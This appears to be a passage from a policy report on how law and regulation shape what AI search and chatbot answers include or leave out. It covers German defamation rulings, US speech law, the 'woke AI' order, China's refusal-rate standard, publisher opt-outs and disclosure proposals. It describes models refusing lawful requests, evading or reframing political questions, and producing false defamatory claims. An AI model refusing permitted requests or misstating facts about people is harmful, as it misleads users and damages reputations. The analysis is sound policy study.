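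The rulings concern false and damaging statements about a person or company. They do not make companies liable for everything in an AI answer. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two cases.

### Why liability can lead to omissions

A company that is liable for what its AI writes, but not for what it leaves out, has a reason to leave out anything risky. If Google showed no AI Overview when somebody searched for a company's name and "scam", the Overview could not defame that company, but it also could not warn people about a real scam. People who were scammed without a warning would struggle to sue, because they would have to show that Google had a legal duty to warn them.

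The pressure is strongest once a court issues an order. AI answers vary from one search to the next, and the Munich court noted that Google could not rule out repeating the false claims. Google could reduce the risk of a fine by blocking all overviews about the publisher, including accurate reports of customers' complaints. Rich companies could exploit this by threatening to sue over every critical answer, while a small business might not be able to afford a lawyer when an AI answer defames it.

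However, the case also shows that a company can correct an answer without removing it. By the time of the judgment, the AI Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court suggested a similarly modest remedy, comparing the overview with the pages it was based on. It also considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only when somebody complains, but did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. A duty that began only after a complaint would give Google less reason to avoid whole subjects in advance. Google told the court that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence.

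Even if Google removed its overviews on risky subjects, users would still have the ordinary search results, whereas users of a chatbot or shopping agent may have no such list.

### The First Amendment and AI answers

In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, so it gives users no claim against a private company that refuses their request. It may also protect what the company leaves out. In 2014, a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit by eight people who wrote about democracy in China. They complained that the Chinese search engine Baidu had left such writing out of its American results, allegedly at Beijing's request. The court treated Baidu's selection as an editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects.

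The Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A state therefore cannot force the company to carry more views just to achieve a better balance. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection would apply if a company left the decision to an AI. A person who tells a model to remove "hateful" posts may not know which posts it will remove.

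The law is less settled for text that an AI writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech. The Munich court, applying German law, accepted that Google had freedom of expression but gave less weight to an AI-generated opinion because it did not reflect any person's convictions.

If American courts protected only deliberate choices, a company defending an unexplained bias would be better off claiming that the bias was intentional.

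Section 230, a federal law from 1996, gives online companies a second defence by protecting them from liability for information that others provide. It clearly covers a list of links, but an AI summary is a harder case because the company whose model writes the text may be partly responsible for creating it. Section 230 also protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith, and courts have often used the law to dismiss complaints about removed content. Omissions are therefore legally safer than statements in the United States too.

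Companies may also avoid liability for false statements more easily in American courts than in Munich. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. It did so partly because OpenAI had warned users about such errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The Munich court, by contrast, held Google responsible even if users knew they should check for errors.

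### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into them. It does not apply to models sold to the public, but a company that trains one model for both markets may change it for everyone.

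The order's examples of bias include critical race theory and systemic racism, ideas mainly associated with the American left. If a federal researcher asks why black Americans are less likely to own their homes, an answer that left out the history of housing discrimination would be incomplete, but a cautious supplier might worry that an official would see its inclusion as ideological. Losing a contract can be expensive, especially since the order makes suppliers pay for shutting down a model that breaks the rules.

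In December 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies practical guidance on the order. It told them to collect documents such as the model's usage policy and a description of its limits, and to give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about the developer's bias tests and any changes other companies have made to the model. These requirements are useful whichever political side a bias favours, but they do not settle which answers are neutral, so an agency could still apply the rule unevenly.

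Since January 2026, a Texas law has banned AI systems built with the sole intention of infringing people's constitutional rights. The law will rarely help someone whose request a chatbot refuses, because sole intention is hard to prove and the First Amendment generally doesn't restrict private companies.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general used consumer protection law to demand information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a test in which several chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might deceive consumers. But a ranking like this is an opinion, and an official who can investigate companies over an unwelcome opinion can push them towards flattering politicians or refusing to answer.

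The federal government has also tried to limit the states' power over AI answers. In December 2025, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. Officials then have to decide which answers are truthful, so the disagreement shifts to that question.

### China's rules on refusals

Chinese law is much more explicit. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values". Their products must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. The rules also forbid discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex. A company that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it, including by retraining, and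 report it to the authorities.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse to help organise people. This is consistent with the rule's reference to mobilisation, but their experiment could not establish that regulation was the cause.

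A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical requirements for these duties. Companies need one list of at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to give acceptable answers to some sensitive questions. This may explain why Chinese models often evade or reframe a question without openly refusing it.

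A limit on refusals might do little for free expression if the government also decides what counts as a good answer. A country with strong protections for speech could still borrow the idea of measuring refusals. For example, without setting a target, it could require developers to publish how often their models refuse lawful requests.

The 2023 rules cover only services available to the public in mainland China, so an American company that uses a Chinese model for customers in Ohio has no duty to uphold socialist values. But if the model's training reflects the Chinese rules, the restrictions can still affect the answers those customers get. This is one of the concerns in the House chairs' report on Chinese models.

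### Publishers' control over their pages

Competition law can affect what an AI product leaves out by changing which pages it may use. Google has so much power over search that many newspapers feel they have to let it use their pages. If they can stay out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or hiding the text under their links, they risk losing more readers than they would have lost to AI Overviews.

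In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose special rules on the company. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search, and that it credit the publishers whose work it uses. It also proposed that Google show it ranks websites fairly, including in its AI features.

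The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google abused its dominant position by using publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment, and by making publishers give up their place in Google Search if they refused.

These measures would give publishers more bargaining power, but could make AI answers worse for readers. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, and an easier way to opt out might widen that gap. If the extra bargaining power led to licensing deals instead, more good reporting could appear in the answers. The fair-ranking rule would help publishers that want to appear there, although "fair" raises the same difficulty as "neutral".

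### Who decides what is neutral?

A rule against political bias needs somebody to decide what an unbiased answer looks like. Suppose a law required chatbots to treat Japan's parties neutrally. There are several defensible ways to do this, and each helps different parties. Equal space for all eleven parties on the ballot would give a tiny party as much attention as the government. Space in proportion to seats in parliament would favour the parties already in power and hide new ones. Matching the amount of press coverage would copy any bias in the newspapers.

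Whoever chooses the method gains some power over what voters read. A government could use that power to protect itself. A company that feared a fine might remove political answers altogether, which would treat every party equally but wouldn't help voters.

Some rules avoid most of this problem because they have a clearer test. A court can decide whether a company ran a subscription scam without deciding which political party deserves more attention. A regulator can also require a shopping agent to label paid recommendations. Political neutrality rarely has such a test, so the case for disclosure on political topics is stronger than the case for prescribing answers.

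### What disclosure would and wouldn't reveal

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies make three kinds of disclosure. They should publish the government requests that affect their models, from training to everyday use, along with their policy for demands that conflict with human rights. They should tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure, including informal pressure, has influenced an answer. And they should give the businesses and governments that build on their models a standard document describing their approach to safety and risk.

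The developers that the Board tested tell users not to break local laws, but their current terms don't make clear which country's laws count as local when, for example, a person in Brisbane writes about China. A published policy would settle that question.

AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates algorithms, has proposed closing a gap in EU law. In the organisation's report, Çetin and colleagues distinguish two ways companies control AI answers. A company can shape the model's behaviour in advance through training, which the AI Act mainly covers, or filter particular questions and answers once the product is in use, which the DSA mainly covers. How the rules apply also depends on the kind of product, such as Copilot inside Bing, Gemini among Google's services, or ChatGPT on its own. The researchers want all AI search to face both the AI Act's checks before release and DSA-style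 oversight. ChatGPT's designation has since closed part of this gap, but a chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users is still not subject to the DSA's strictest duties.

The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, another investigative organisation, is already using this right to study whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

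| Measure | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of government requests | Orders and pressure from officials | Restrictions that a model learned from censored text without any request |
| Notice to the user | The law or policy behind a deliberate refusal | Refusals that the company cannot explain, and sources that never appeared |
| Document for product makers | Known limits of the foundation model | Bias from the product's own search, filters or system prompt |
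| DSA-style assessment of all AI search | The risks a company found and its response | Risks that the company did not look for |
| Data for approved researchers | Pages that a product retrieved but did not use | Pages that never entered the index, unless the data covers crawling too |

The Board found no evidence that any government had asked for the refusals in the Board's own test, so a list of government requests would probably have done little to explain them. An empty list would still be evidence against deliberate censorship, provided that the company was honest and no government had ordered it to keep a request secret.

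The document for product makers could be more useful if it included test results as well as general descriptions. A developer could report, for example, how often its model refuses to criticise governments that punish criticism, compared with governments that permit it. A product maker could then choose another model or test whether its own instructions reduce the difference. A test like the Board's takes only about 1,400 requests per model, so a developer could repeat it for every new version.
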